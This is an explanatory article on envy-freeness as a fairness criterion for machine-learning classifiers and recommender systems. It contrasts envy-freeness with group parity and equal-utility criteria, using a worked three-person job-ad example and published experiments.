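# Envy-freeness as a fairness criterion for classifiers, recommender systems and learned policies

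## What does it mean for one user to envy another?

Envy-freeness is a fairness criterion for systems that give different things to different people, such as a bank choosing which credit card to offer or a site choosing which job advertisement to show. One user envies another if they would rather have what the system gave the other user. The system is envy-free if no user envies another.

Envy-freeness allows a system to treat people differently as long as nobody would rather have someone else's outcome. For example, a nurse and an engineer can see entirely different job ads, at different salaries, if each prefers their own.

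### The test in economics

Economists had the idea first, as a way to judge how a group divides up goods. Duncan Foley proposed it in 1967, in a study of economies with both private and public goods. His instruction, which Velez (2016) quotes in *Fairness and externalities*, was to ask each person to "imagine changing places with every other"; if nobody is willing, the allocation is equitable. (Jan Tinbergen had already spent a few pages on the same test in 1953, after talking it over with the physicist Paul Ehrenfest, but Thomson (2007), in *Fair Allocation Rules*, credits Foley with making it known.)

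The other standard reference is Varian's *Equity, envy, and efficiency* (1974). As Hervés-Beloso, Khan and Moreno-Garcia (2025) recount in *On No-Envy and Fair Allocations in General Equilibrium Theory*, Varian called an allocation without envy "equitable" and kept the word "fair" for one that is also efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. The second condition matters because the test for envy only compares people's shares with one another and doesn't measure whether any of the shares are good. Dividing every good equally prevents envy because all the bundles are identical, even if half the group dislikes one of the goods. Giving everyone nothing also passes the test, as Aird, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Envy-Free but Still Unfair*.

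One classic way to get both properties is to give everyone the same budget and let them trade at market prices. Nobody then envies anybody, because each person could have afforded what the others bought but chose something else. Velez draws the more general lesson that an allocation is envy-free exactly when each person, offered a choice of all the bundles the group ended up with, would be content to pick the one they already hold. Envy-freeness is therefore a kind of equal opportunity, in which everyone chooses from the same menu.

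The market argument fails when budgets differ, since a poorer person may well envy a richer one. Hervés-Beloso and colleagues think such envy should not count, and would restrict the test to people who started with the same resources. The basic definition compares everyone with everyone else, regardless of their starting resources.

"Envy" is a technical term here, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes from the emotion. One person envies another whenever they prefer the other's bundle to their own, regardless of how they feel about it. Thomson notes that a neutral phrase like "permutation-proof" might be more accurate, but keeps "envy" because it is the standard term.

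### The definition for a policy

*Envy-Free Classification* (Balcan, Dick, Noothigattu and Procaccia, 2018) applied the test to machine learning. Its model has a set of people, a finite set of outcomes (say, the ads a site could show) and a utility function u(x, y), which gives the value of outcome y to person x as a number between 0 and 1. A policy h assigns each person x a probability distribution over outcomes, h(x). A policy that always shows x the same ad puts all of the probability on that ad. h is called a classifier in the paper, but the definition is the same whether the outcomes are decisions or recommendations.

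Since h(x) may be random, its value to a person is an average. Write u(x, h(x)) for the expected utility: take each outcome, multiply its probability under h(x) by its value to x, and add up. Then the policy h is envy-free if

u(x, h(x)) ≥ u(x, h(x′)) for all people x and x′.

The first argument of u is x on both sides of the inequality because person x judges both outcomes, their own and that of x′, using only x's preferences. If the inequality fails, x envies x′ by the size of the shortfall, u(x, h(x′)) − u(x, h(x)); otherwise, the envy is zero. For populations too large to check pair by pair, relaxed versions allow a little envy, or envy in a small share of pairs.

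Economists praise envy-freeness for avoiding interpersonal comparisons of utility, because it only compares how much the same user values different outcomes. Any criterion that tries to equalize satisfaction needs to compare it between people, and there is no agreed way to establish that a utility of 0.8 for one person is more satisfaction than 0.6 for another.

Recommender systems need a slightly richer version, because a user turns up many times and in different situations. Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2021), in *Online certification of preference-based fairness for personalized recommender systems*, give each user m a separate policy πₘ, which maps a context c to probabilities over items. The context might be a search query, or the song that the user has just played. The utility of any policy π to user m is then

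uₘ(π) = Σ qₘ(c) · π(a | c) · ρₘ(a | c), summed over all contexts c and items a,

where qₘ(c) is how often user m is in context c, and ρₘ(a | c) is the average reward that m gets from item a in that context. The system is envy-free if uₘ(πₘ) ≥ uₘ(πₙ) for every pair of users m and n. An item can be a single product or a whole ranked list.

In uₘ(πₙ), user m keeps their own contexts and tastes and borrows only user n's policy. A listener who envies another listener wants her recommender to choose what follows the songs he plays, rather than wanting her actual playlist.

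### Ana, Ben and Cleo

Suppose three people use a job site with three ads, one each for engineering, nursing and teaching. The site shows Ana the engineering ad, Ben the nursing ad and Cleo the teaching ad. The table gives the value of each ad to each person.

| | Ana's ad (engineering) | Ben's ad (nursing) | Cleo's ad (teaching) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value to Ana** | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Value to Ben** | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
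| **Value to Cleo** | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Comparing the values within each row shows who envies whom. Ana values her own ad at 0.9 and the others at 0.2 and 0.5, so she envies nobody. Ben values his at 0.8 and the others at 0.3 and 0.4, so he envies nobody either. Cleo values hers at 0.6, Ben's at 0.1 and Ana's at 0.7, so she envies Ana by 0.1. One case of envy among the six comparisons is enough to make the policy not envy-free.

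The envy test doesn't compare different users' values down a column. It doesn't use the fact that Ana values the engineering ad at 0.9 and Cleo at only 0.7, though this might suggest that the ad went to the right person. Suppose Cleo tends to give low scores, and rates the three ads 0.07, 0.01 and 0.06. She still prefers Ana's ad, but the size of her envy is now 0.01. A user's scale doesn't affect whether they envy someone, but the amount of envy is measured in that user's own units. Adding up different users' envy therefore brings back the comparison across people that the test was supposed to avoid. Aird and colleagues instead count the users who envy someone.

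There is more than one way to remove Cleo's envy. The obvious one is to show her the engineering ad as well. She moves from 0.6 to 0.7, Ana and Ben keep what they had, and no one envies anyone else.

Suppose instead that the site has to show Cleo the teaching ad, perhaps because a school is paying for it. The site must then make Ana's outcome less attractive to Cleo. If each person must always see the same ad, Ana can't have the engineering ad, and the best remaining ad for her is teaching, at 0.5. With a random policy the site can do better. It could show Ana the engineering ad five times in six and the nursing ad once in six. To Cleo, that mixture is worth 5/6 × 0.7 + 1/6 × 0.1 = 0.6, the same as her own outcome, so she no longer envies Ana. The mixture is worth about 0.78 to Ana, so she doesn't want to swap either, and Ben still much prefers seeing the nursing ad every time. This works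 because Cleo values the nursing ad so little that showing it to Ana occasionally is enough to remove Cleo's envy.

This repair is rather perverse, since Ana loses something and nobody gains, but it shows why the definition allows random outcomes. Balcan and Noothigattu prove that the lowest loss an envy-free policy can achieve may be arbitrarily many times higher without randomness than with it. Randomness helps because a policy that suits the decision-maker but causes envy, and so can't be used alone, can become envy-free when mixed with a policy under which people strongly prefer their own outcomes.

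### Ads are not cake

Showing Cleo the engineering ad took nothing away from Ana. That could not happen with a cake, and it is the main difference between the economists' problem and this one. A slice of cake is *rival*: if one person eats it, nobody else can. An ad or a song is *non-rival*, because the system can give it to any number of people. (Balcan and Noothigattu use the word "non-excludable", which economists normally keep for goods that one cannot stop people from using. The property that their argument needs is non-rivalry.)

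If the job ads were rival, with one copy of each and one ad per person, none of the six ways to hand them out would be free of envy. Cleo would envy Ana if Ana got the engineering ad, Ana would envy Cleo if Cleo got it, and both would envy Ben if he did. Velez makes the general point that when two people want the same object and care about nothing else, one of them will want to swap. Economists usually solve this with money. Roommates, for instance, can charge more rent for the better bedroom until nobody wants to swap, provided that they care enough about money and there is enough of it.

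Non-rival outcomes need no such device. A policy that gives every person their favourite outcome is envy-free, because nobody can value another person's outcome more than their own favourite. Do and colleagues make this observation, as do Balcan and Noothigattu. In the example, this policy gives engineering to Ana and Cleo, and nursing to Ben.

A system can eliminate envy by giving people what they want, so testing for envy is useful only when something prevents the system from doing that. In practice, this is usually the case.

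The system's own aims often conflict with giving each user their favourite outcome. Balcan and Noothigattu give the decision-maker a loss function, which measures how bad it is for the decision-maker to assign a given outcome to a given person, and look for the envy-free policy with the lowest expected loss. If loss and utility always agreed, the envy constraint would have no effect. They conflict when a school pays more than an engineering firm for the attention of Cleo, who prefers the firm's ad. The site may then show Cleo something other than her favourite, but not something she likes less than what it shows Ana.

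Ignorance of users' preferences has the same effect, even without a conflict of interest. The site may try to show Cleo her favourite ad but wrongly predict that it is the one for teaching. Limited capacity can sometimes be the cause too. If the engineering firm has paid for only a fixed number of showings, users compete for the ad much as they would for cake. (They compete for the job itself however many people see the ad.) A simple model may also be too coarse to distinguish Cleo from people who prefer teaching.

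In all of these cases, envy is useful because it shows that the system could give a user a better outcome that it already gives to someone else. Do and colleagues base their notion of unfairness on this failure to give a user a better recommendation when one is available to others. The test can't detect poor service when no other user gets anything better. If the site showed all three people the nursing ad, Ana would get 0.2 and Cleo 0.1, so both would be badly served, but nobody would envy anyone because all three would have the same ad.

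### Where the numbers come from

A real site does not know its users' utilities, so it has to use some part of their behaviour, usually clicks, as a stand-in for what they value. Balcan and Noothigattu call the expected click-through rate, the share of showings that lead to a click, "an excellent proxy for utility" in advertising. A service can also collect ratings or ask people what they want. Each of these measures differs a little from what the user values. A click shows that an ad caught somebody's attention, ratings come only from people who bother to rate, and people who ask for documentaries do not always watch them.

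"Excellent" is probably too generous for clicks, but some of their errors don't affect the envy test. Some people click on everything, which inflates their whole row of the table by the same factor. This does no harm, because the test only compares numbers within a row. Errors specific to particular items can change the result. Suppose the engineering ad has a dull headline, so that Cleo would click on it 5% of the time, against 6% for the teaching ad. The test would then find that she envies nobody, even though she still envies Ana based on what she would like to see. A flashy headline on an ad that Cleo does not want would make the test report envy where there is none.

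Even a perfect proxy leaves some entries in the table missing. Users react only to what the system shows them, so, as Do and colleagues stress, their preferences are only partly observed, and those preferences may shift over time with what they see. The site in the example has plenty of evidence for the diagonal entries, which record each person's response to their own ad, but envy also depends on how they would respond to other people's ads. The crucial entry is Cleo's 0.7 for engineering, which the site cannot observe without showing her the ad.

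## How does envy-freeness differ from group parity?

Most fairness tests for algorithms are group parity criteria. They divide people into groups, usually by sex or race, and compare how often each group gets a good outcome or suffers from a mistake. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) attributes their popularity to their simplicity. Their results can differ sharply from those of envy-freeness, mostly because they take no account of what people want, such as how much Cleo would like the engineering ad.

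### Parity in decisions

The simplest criterion is statistical parity, also known as demographic parity. Let h(x) = 1 mean that person x gets the good decision, such as a loan, and let A be the person's group. Statistical parity requires that

Pr[h(x) = 1 | A = a] is the same for every group a.

Under group parity, if a bank approves 60% of the men who apply, it must approve 60% of the women. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) treats this as a stronger version of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule". That rule requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate.

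Statistical parity ignores whether the applicants would repay. If repayment rates differ between groups, even a bank that could predict repayment perfectly would fail the test. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalized odds to avoid this. Let Y = 1 if the applicant would in fact repay, and Y = 0 if not. Equalized odds requires that

Pr[h(x) = 1 | A = a, Y = y] is the same for every group a, both for y = 1 and for y = 0.

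Equalized odds requires a lender to approve applicants who would repay at the same rate in every group, and likewise for applicants who would default. Equal opportunity is weaker and requires this only for applicants who would repay. A perfect predictor satisfies both. Checking either one requires knowing who would repay, but a bank only finds this out for the people it lends to.

Group parity definitions don't include utilities. They work best when everyone wants the same decision, as with loans. Kim and colleagues point out that statistical parity can hurt the group it is meant to protect when its members want different decisions. Suppose a university has enough rooms for all its students. Every out-of-town student wants one, but 30% of local students would rather live at home. If everyone gets what they want, 100% of out-of-town students and 70% of local students have rooms, which violates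 parity. To satisfy parity, the university would have to house local students against their will or turn away out-of-town students who want a room.

Their remedy, *preference-informed* statistical parity, allows a departure from parity if every member of the protected group likes their decision at least as much as the one they would get under some policy that satisfies parity and leaves everyone else's decision unchanged. The housing policy passes because no local student would prefer a policy that gave everyone a room.

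### Parity in recommendations

A recommender has many possible outcomes, and usually none suits everybody. Do and colleagues describe two criteria that auditors use instead. *Recommendation parity* requires every group (or, in the strict version, every user) to get the same distribution of items. If engineering ads make up 40% of what men see, they must also make up 40% of what women see. *Equal user utility* requires all users, or all groups on average, to get the same utility from their own recommendations. In the notation of the previous section, uₘ(πₘ) = uₙ(πₙ) for all users m and n. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, says that research on fairness to users typically concerns differences in how well recommendations work for different users.

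| Criterion | Data needed | Compares utilities across people? |
|---|---|---|
| **Statistical parity** | Decisions and group membership | No |
| **Equal opportunity, equalized odds** | The same, plus true outcomes (Y) | No |
| **Recommendation parity** | Recommendations, and group membership for the group version | No |
| **Equal user utility** | Each user's utility for their own recommendations, and group membership for the group version | Yes |
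| **Envy-freeness** | Each user's utility for their own and for other users' recommendations | No |

### The three job ads again

Suppose Ana and Cleo are in one group and Ben is in another, and a policy shows each of them their favourite ads, which are engineering for Ana and Cleo and nursing for Ben. Nobody envies anyone, and total utility is 0.9 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.4. But one group sees only engineering ads and the other sees only nursing ads, so the policy violates recommendation parity about as badly as possible.

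Showing everyone the engineering ad satisfies recommendation parity, and it is envy-free because all three people see the same ad. But total utility falls to 1.9, entirely because Ben's drops from 0.8 to 0.3. Envy-freeness permits this bad policy, but it also permits the better one, which recommendation parity forbids.

Parity between groups doesn't prevent envy either. Suppose the site shows Ana the teaching ad, Cleo the engineering ad, and Ben each of the two ads half the time. Each group then sees the two ads equally often. But Ana envies Cleo by 0.4, and Ben envies Ana slightly, because he values the teaching ad at 0.4 and his own mixture at 0.35.

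Equal user utility gives different answers again. When everyone sees their favourite ad, Ana and Cleo average 0.8 and Ben also gets 0.8, so the group version holds, but only because of the scales they use. If Cleo gave lower scores and rated the engineering ad 0.07 instead of 0.7, her group's average would drop to 0.485. The site would then look biased against her group, even though she would still see her favourite ad.

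The individual version fails because Ana, Ben and Cleo have different utilities, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. No ad is worth more than 0.7 to Cleo, so the site can equalize utility only by lowering Ana's and Ben's. It could show Ana engineering half the time and teaching half the time, and show Ben nursing three times in four and teaching once in four. Everyone would then get 0.7, but the total would fall from 2.4 to 2.1 and Cleo would gain nothing. Ana would also envy Cleo by 0.2, because Cleo would still see the engineering ad every time. To equalize utility without any envy, the site would have to lower all three to about 0.63, for a total of 1.9.

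### What equal utility costs

In a 2021 experiment, Do and colleagues measured this effect on a larger scale, using the listening histories of about 1,900 users of the music service Last.fm and film ratings by 2,000 users from the MovieLens dataset. Most users had heard or rated only a small part of the catalogue, so the researchers filled in the gaps with a standard model and treated the completed data as everyone's true preferences.

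They then computed two sets of policies directly from this table. One simply gives each user the best available recommendation. The other maximizes

Σ uₘ(πₘ) − b·√D, where D = Σ (uₘ(πₘ) − ū)²,

with both sums over all users m. Here ū is the average utility, so D measures how widely utilities are spread, and b = 50 sets the strength of the penalty. This pushes utilities together without forcing them to be exactly equal.

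| | Last.fm, best for each user | Last.fm, equal-utility penalty | MovieLens, best for each user | MovieLens, equal-utility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total utility** | 1726 | 1552 | 1761 | 1671 |
| **Average envy** | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| **Users with envy above 0.05** | 0% | 61% | 0% | 13% |

A user's envy here means their envy toward the user they envy most. The penalty reduced total utility by about 10% on Last.fm and 5% on MovieLens, and most Last.fm users still envied someone.

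The zeros in the table are expected, since those users all have their favourites. The size of the other numbers is more informative, but it comes from simulated preferences and a single penalty strength, and it depends on how utility is measured. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *Hidden Disparities in Ranking*, define a user's utility as the attention a ranking gives to the items the user goes on to interact with, divided by the most attention any ranking could have given those items. A score of 1 means the best possible ranking for that user. They divide by this maximum because users with few interactions would otherwise get low scores however good their rankings were.

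If Do and colleagues had also divided each user's utility by the best that user could get, their first set of policies would have given everybody exactly 1. Equal utility would then have cost nothing and caused no envy. So the experiment is good evidence against equalizing raw utilities, but not against equal user utility in every form. (Dividing doesn't avoid comparisons between people, though. It just assumes that everyone's best ranking is equally good for them, including someone for whom the catalogue has very little.)

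Group parity can lower utility when a recommender can't give everyone their best ranking, which is the normal case. Taturyan and colleagues note that equally poor rankings satisfy parity just as well as equally good ones, so a recommender can reach it by *levelling down*, which means making the better-off worse off while nobody gains. They found a clear case on MovieLens when they tested CatFAIR, an earlier method that pushes a recommender to show men and women the same share of each film genre regardless of their tastes. CatFAIR closed the gap between women and men in Romance by halving the utility that women got from the genre. Taturyan and colleagues' own method limits the gap and also sets a target utility for each genre. It narrowed the gap in every genre and changed each genre's utility by less than 10%.

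Averages can also hide disparities that point in opposite directions. Taturyan and colleagues simulated a job platform on which men and women had the same interests, but the platform's records omitted some of the women's interest in managerial jobs and some of the men's interest in administrative ones. The platform underserved women on managerial jobs and men on administrative jobs, but the two gaps cancelled out, so average utility was almost equal between the sexes. A woman who wanted to be a manager would presumably have preferred the ranking shown to a man with the same interests, so a test for envy might have detected these disparities.

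### The case for parity

Parity seems to be a cruder test, and it can make people worse off. The best argument for it is that people's preferences may themselves be a product of discrimination. Suppose Ben prefers nursing because every adviser he had told him that people like him don't become engineers. He doesn't envy Ana, so the site passes the envy test. A test for recommendation parity would still detect the difference in recommendations, whatever its cause.

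There is plenty of evidence that career preferences form in this way. *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reviews research in which girls in kindergarten already chose mostly traditional female careers, such as teaching and nursing. It also cites work that found women had less confidence in mathematics because they had had fewer chances to learn it and fewer role models.

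Wang and colleagues also built a system that suggests college majors based on users' Facebook likes. The system represents each user's likes as a vector. To remove gender, they found the direction from the average man's vector to the average woman's, and subtracted each user's component along that direction. The resulting recommendations were fairer by their measures and no less accurate. But when they showed recommendations to more than 200 college students, the students on average preferred the original, gender-aware system. Whether a student accepted a recommendation was also significantly correlated with the gender disparity they perceived in that career.

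This is a problem for any criterion that relies on preferences. If those students' answers supplied the utilities, a system that steered women and men towards stereotypical careers could do well on a test for envy. The comparison is imperfect, because the debiased system also corrected against recommending popular majors, and some students may simply have disliked the more obscure suggestions. The result is also a problem for parity, since recommending engineering to someone who ignores the recommendation achieves little.

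The strength of this argument depends on what the system recommends. *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems* (2018) treats differences between the sexes as natural in clothing recommendations but undesirable in job postings. Kim and colleagues favour using preferences but accept that fairness in some legal settings may require going against them. They also worry that a system may estimate a minority's preferences less accurately than the majority's, which would reintroduce the bias through the utilities.

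The other advantage of parity is that outsiders can check it. An auditor needs to know what each person saw and which group they belong to, but not what they wanted. Do and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Datta and colleagues, which found that women received fewer online ads for high-paying jobs than equally qualified men. An audit for envy would also have had to establish how much the women valued the ads that went to the men. Do and colleagues would find this out by showing users each other's recommendations, which requires the platform's cooperation. They argue that the extra access is worthwhile because a disparity alone doesn't prove that one group was worse off. That is true, but a regulator without that access may still have to start from the disparity.

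### Does parity ever rule out envy?

The job ads showed that equal rates between groups are compatible with envy, although the group version of envy-freeness can contain parity as a special case. Mendez and Kampik (2026) claim a separate, narrower connection in *The AR Fairness Metamodel*. Their first proposition is that group fairness prevents envy between people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex or race. They argue that if one such person envied the other, this would contradict group fairness, which should have given both the same resource or an equivalent one.

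This doesn't follow, because group fairness only constrains averages, as one of their own examples shows. Six people, A to F, apply for a loan, and only D, E and F have a protected attribute. The bank accepts A, B, E and F, which is two out of three in each group, so group fairness holds. The example includes only one other attribute, which matters for the loan, and neither A nor D has it. A and D therefore differ only in the protected attribute, but A gets the loan and D doesn't, so D envies A if D wants the loan.

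The proposition requires the stronger assumption that the bank treats all applicants with the same relevant attributes alike. Equal acceptance rates for men and women with those attributes are not enough. If two men and two women have identical qualifications, the bank could accept one man and one woman and leave the other two envious.

Mendez and Kampik's general formula for group fairness also ignores who receives what. It adds up each person's utility for every resource, whether or not they receive it, and compares the group averages. For the three job ads, the sums are 1.6 for Ana, 1.5 for Ben and 1.4 for Cleo, so both groups average 1.5 and the site passes no matter which ads it shows. Mendez and Kampik presumably meant to count only the resources that each person receives, but that would still be a condition on averages.

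Their second proposition is more defensible than the first. It states that individual fairness, which requires similar outcomes for people who are similar in the relevant respects, prevents envy among people in the same relevant category. This is true if "similar outcomes" means identical outcomes for everyone in the category, since nobody can prefer an outcome identical to their own.

Individual fairness allows a little envy when it lets outcomes differ a little. Kim and colleagues write it as D(π(i), π(j)) ≤ d(i, j), where d(i, j) measures how different persons i and j are for the task, and D measures how different their outcome distributions, π(i) and π(j), are. One choice of D is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. With this choice and utilities between 0 and 1, swapping one distribution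 for the other changes anyone's expected utility by at most D. So i's envy of j is at most d(i, j), which is zero if the two are identical for the task.

Individual fairness does not prevent envy between people who differ in the relevant respects. A bank that lends to everyone with the relevant attribute and to nobody without it is individually fair, but every rejected applicant who wanted a loan envies the people who got one.

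## Does maximizing average predicted reward remove envy?

Most recommenders predict a reward, such as a click or a rating, for each item a user could see, and try to maximize the average reward rather than achieve parity or envy-freeness. Under ideal conditions, this also removes envy. Real systems rarely meet those conditions, and optimizing more aggressively for predicted reward can then create envy.

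### The ideal case

Giving everyone their favourite outcome removes envy, and the same argument covers whole policies. Let Π be the set of policies that the system can choose from, and suppose that it knows every user's true utilities. If it gives each user m the policy πₘ* in Π that has the highest utility to m, then

uₘ(πₘ*) ≥ uₘ(πₙ*) for all users m and n,

because πₙ* also comes from Π and so can't be better for m, as Do and colleagues show.

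If the system can choose each user's policy independently, maximizing the average predicted reward leads to the same policies as maximizing each user's predicted reward separately. With M users, the average is (1/M) Σ uₘ(πₘ). Each policy appears in only one term, so the sum is highest when every term is at its maximum.

Π can exclude some policies, but it must be the same for every user. Do and colleagues illustrate this with two rules that protect items rather than users. The first gives each category of items a share of every user's attention in proportion to the number of items in it. This restricts all users in the same way, so the best policies under it are still envy-free. The second sets the shares according to how relevant each category is to each user, which can create envy. Someone who loves jazz and also likes folk has to hear some folk, and may envy a listener who likes only jazz.

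The converse is false, since an envy-free system may give nobody their best policy. Do and colleagues point out that envy-freeness would imply near-optimality if the users' policies, taken together, came close to covering every policy that could be best for someone. That is a lot of policies, since even three ads and ten contexts give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to pick one ad per context.

### Wrong predictions

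Suppose that the system has only predicted utilities û, and that these are off by at most η for every user and every outcome. If it gives each person x the policy with the highest predicted utility, then for any other person x′

u(x, h(x)) ≥ û(x, h(x)) − η ≥ û(x, h(x′)) − η ≥ u(x, h(x′)) − 2η,

so nobody's envy exceeds 2η. On the job site, Cleo values the engineering ad at 0.7 and the teaching ad at 0.6. If the site underrates the first by slightly more than 0.05 and overrates the second by the same amount, it will show her the teaching ad, and she will envy Ana by 0.1.

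The guarantee requires accurate predictions for every user, not just a low average error. A model that predicts perfectly for 999 users and very badly for the thousandth has a low average error, but the thousandth user may envy all the others. Errors may also repeatedly affect the same kind of people. Do and colleagues give the example of recommenders that use browsing history from partner websites. If the partners mostly attract one group of users, the system will have less data about everyone else.

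### Models that are too simple

Many recommenders predict preferences by matrix factorization, which describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers called latent factors. The predicted score of item a for user m is

ŝ(m, a) = Σₖ pₘₖ · qₐₖ,

where pₘₖ and qₐₖ are the k-th numbers for the user and the item. With a single factor, the score is just pₘ · qₐ. As long as the users' numbers are positive, every user then gets the same ranking of items, roughly from most to least popular.

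In their 2021 experiments, Do and colleagues varied the number of factors in their recommendation models from 1 to 256. They trained each model on 70% of the simulated "true" preferences from Last.fm and MovieLens, had it recommend items, and measured envy against the complete preferences. There was no envy with one factor, because all users got the same recommendations. Envy was clearly visible at intermediate numbers of factors, then fell as the models captured preferences better.

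Envy therefore doesn't simply rise as a model gets worse. The crudest model had no envy, and adding some personalization increased envy before further personalization reduced it. That reduction may not carry over to real tastes, which may not fit a factor model as well as the simulated ones did. The researchers generated the "true" preferences with a factor model similar to the recommender, using between 16 and 128 factors, so a large enough recommender could in principle reproduce them.

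Envy also depends on how strongly a policy follows the predictions. The recommenders in these experiments used a *softmax* policy, which shows item a with probability proportional to exp(β · ŝ(m, a)). At β = 0 all items are equally likely, and as β grows the policy approaches always showing the item with the highest score. Using a 48-factor model on both datasets, Do and colleagues found the system envy-free within their tolerances at β = 5, but not at β = 10 (the paper's appendix gives 15). The lower setting avoided envy because it made recommendations more random, and so more alike across users. Following imperfect predictions more closely enlarged the differences between users' policies, including the unjustified ones.

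More recent theory explains who loses when a model is too simple. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, study a recommender with a majority who like popular items and a minority who like niche ones. A low-rank approximation keeps the strongest patterns in the ratings and drops the weakest, which are the minority's preferences. The majority then get their favourites, while the minority get popular items they don't much want. When the researchers fine-tuned a small language model on Goodreads data to recommend young-adult books, it also mostly recommended popular books to readers who would have preferred niche ones.

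Fedorova and colleagues didn't measure envy, and a test for it might well miss this failure, because the minority have nobody to envy if nobody gets the niche books. Envy appears when the model is good enough to serve some people with unusual tastes but not others, which fits the hump in the latent-factor experiment.

### Rewards that are not utilities

Even with perfect predictions, maximizing average reward can leave envy if the reward differs from people's utilities. Suppose the site can predict everyone's utilities exactly, but a school pays it for each showing of the teaching ad, and the payment adds 0.2 to the site's reward. The engineering ad still gives the highest reward for Ana, at 0.9 against 0.7 for the next-best ad, and the nursing ad does for Ben, at 0.8 against 0.6. For Cleo, the teaching ad now gives 0.8 and the engineering ad 0.7, so the site maximizes its average reward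 by showing her the teaching ad. Her own utility from that ad is only 0.6, so she envies Ana by 0.1.

The payment was the same for all three, but it changed only Cleo's ad because she was the closest to indifferent. More generally, Do and colleagues describe this source of envy as a mismatch between the users who like the sponsored items and the users who get them.

### One ad for ten people

The last assumption in the proof is that the system can choose each user's policy separately. Suppose instead that the site sorts its users into clusters and shows everyone in a cluster the same ad. Ana has a cluster to herself. The other cluster contains Cleo and nine people with exactly Ben's preferences. The site knows everyone's utilities and cares about nothing else. These are the choices that matter:

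| Ad for Ana | Ad for the cluster | Ana's utility | Each Ben's utility | Cleo's utility | Average | Cleo's envy of Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineering** | **Nursing** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.745 | 0.6 |
| **Engineering** | **Teaching** | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.464 | 0.1 |
| **Engineering** | **Engineering** | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.391 | 0 |
| **Nursing** | **Nursing** | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.682 | 0 |

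Showing Ana the engineering ad and the cluster the nursing ad maximizes average predicted reward. Cleo gets the ad she likes least because the preferences of nine other people outweigh hers, and she envies Ana by 0.6.

If the site must avoid envy and always show any given person the same ad, its best option is to show everybody the nursing ad, which lowers the average to 0.682. Ana drops from 0.9 to 0.2, and Cleo still gets 0.1. Cleo no longer envies Ana, but only because Ana now sees the same ad. This is levelling down, since Ana loses a great deal and nobody gains anything.

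Randomizing doesn't help, although it did when Cleo had an ad of her own. Cleo already gets her least favourite ad every time, so she would envy Ana if Ana ever saw anything else. The site could compensate Cleo by sometimes showing the cluster a different ad, but the nine Bens would then lose more than Ana would gain.

An optimizer levels down here because any way of removing the envy satisfies the constraint. The sensible fix is to take Cleo out of the cluster and show her the engineering ad, which removes the envy and raises the average to 0.8. Envy is more useful here as a sign that the clusters are too coarse than as a constraint on which ads to show.

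Personalized language models may have the same problem. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the ideal as a separate policy for each user that maximizes that user's expected reward. In practice, according to the survey, these policies often share parameters, or are a single model prompted with different information about each user. Training the model to suit one user can then change what another user gets.

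### Ruling out levelling down

When the site can't split the cluster, it could rule out any policy that is worse for someone and better for nobody than an alternative. Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, propose a rule of this kind for welfare and health programmes, under the motto "first do no harm". The policymaker first finds the *Pareto frontier*, the set of policies under which neither of two groups can gain unless the other loses, and then picks the least unfair policy from that set, by whatever measure they prefer. If unfairness means a gap between the groups' benefits, a programme that treats nobody is perfectly fair, but the first step excludes it because it isn't on the frontier.

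They tested the method on 335 finalists for an entrepreneurship programme, with at most 150 places. About a quarter of the finalists were women, and the outcome was whether a student later worked in a startup. Maximizing average welfare gave an estimated welfare of 0.376 for women and 0.272 for men. Viviano and Bradic then added two common fairness constraints, which barred the rule from using gender and required it to benefit women at least as much as men on average. Welfare fell to 0.331 for women and 0.265 for men, so the constraints left both groups worse off. (The difference for men is too small to mean much in a sample of this size.)

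Viviano and Bradic also tried envy as the measure of unfairness. With one set of student characteristics, the least envious policy on the frontier gave each group the same welfare as maximizing the average did. With another set, it raised women's welfare from 0.351 to 0.372 and lowered men's from 0.235 to 0.195.

This is only loosely related to Cleo's envy. In their model, a woman compares her outcome with what she would get if she had the men's characteristics as well as the men's policy. The measure also adds up the two groups' envy without setting negative values to zero, so one group's satisfaction can cancel the other's envy. The treatment is also partly rival, because places are limited.

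Efficiency also doesn't guarantee a good average. If the rule is applied to the cluster example with each person as a separate group, Ana must see the engineering ad, since any other ad would hurt her and help nobody. Preventing Cleo's envy then requires showing the cluster the engineering ad too. Compared with the assignment that has the best average, Cleo gains 0.6 and nine people lose 0.5 each. That is a large total loss for removing one person's envy, although it isn't levelling down, because Cleo is better off.

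### Whose scale counts?

Differences in how high users' reported numbers are matter when the system chooses one policy for a cluster, but not when it can choose each user's policy separately. If all of Cleo's utilities are multiplied by 10, she values engineering at 7, teaching at 6 and nursing at 1. The cluster's total is then 9.7 for engineering, 9.6 for teaching and 8.2 for nursing, so showing everybody the engineering ad gives the highest average. Before the change, the nursing ad did. Cleo's tastes are the same, but the best ad for the cluster changes because her numbers now outweigh those of the nine other people.

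The change multiplies every difference between Cleo's utilities by the same positive number, so it doesn't affect whom she envies or which policies are envy-free. But it can change which envy-free policy the system chooses, if the system chooses by the average. The envy-free policy with the highest average was nursing for everyone on the old scale and is engineering for everyone on the new one.

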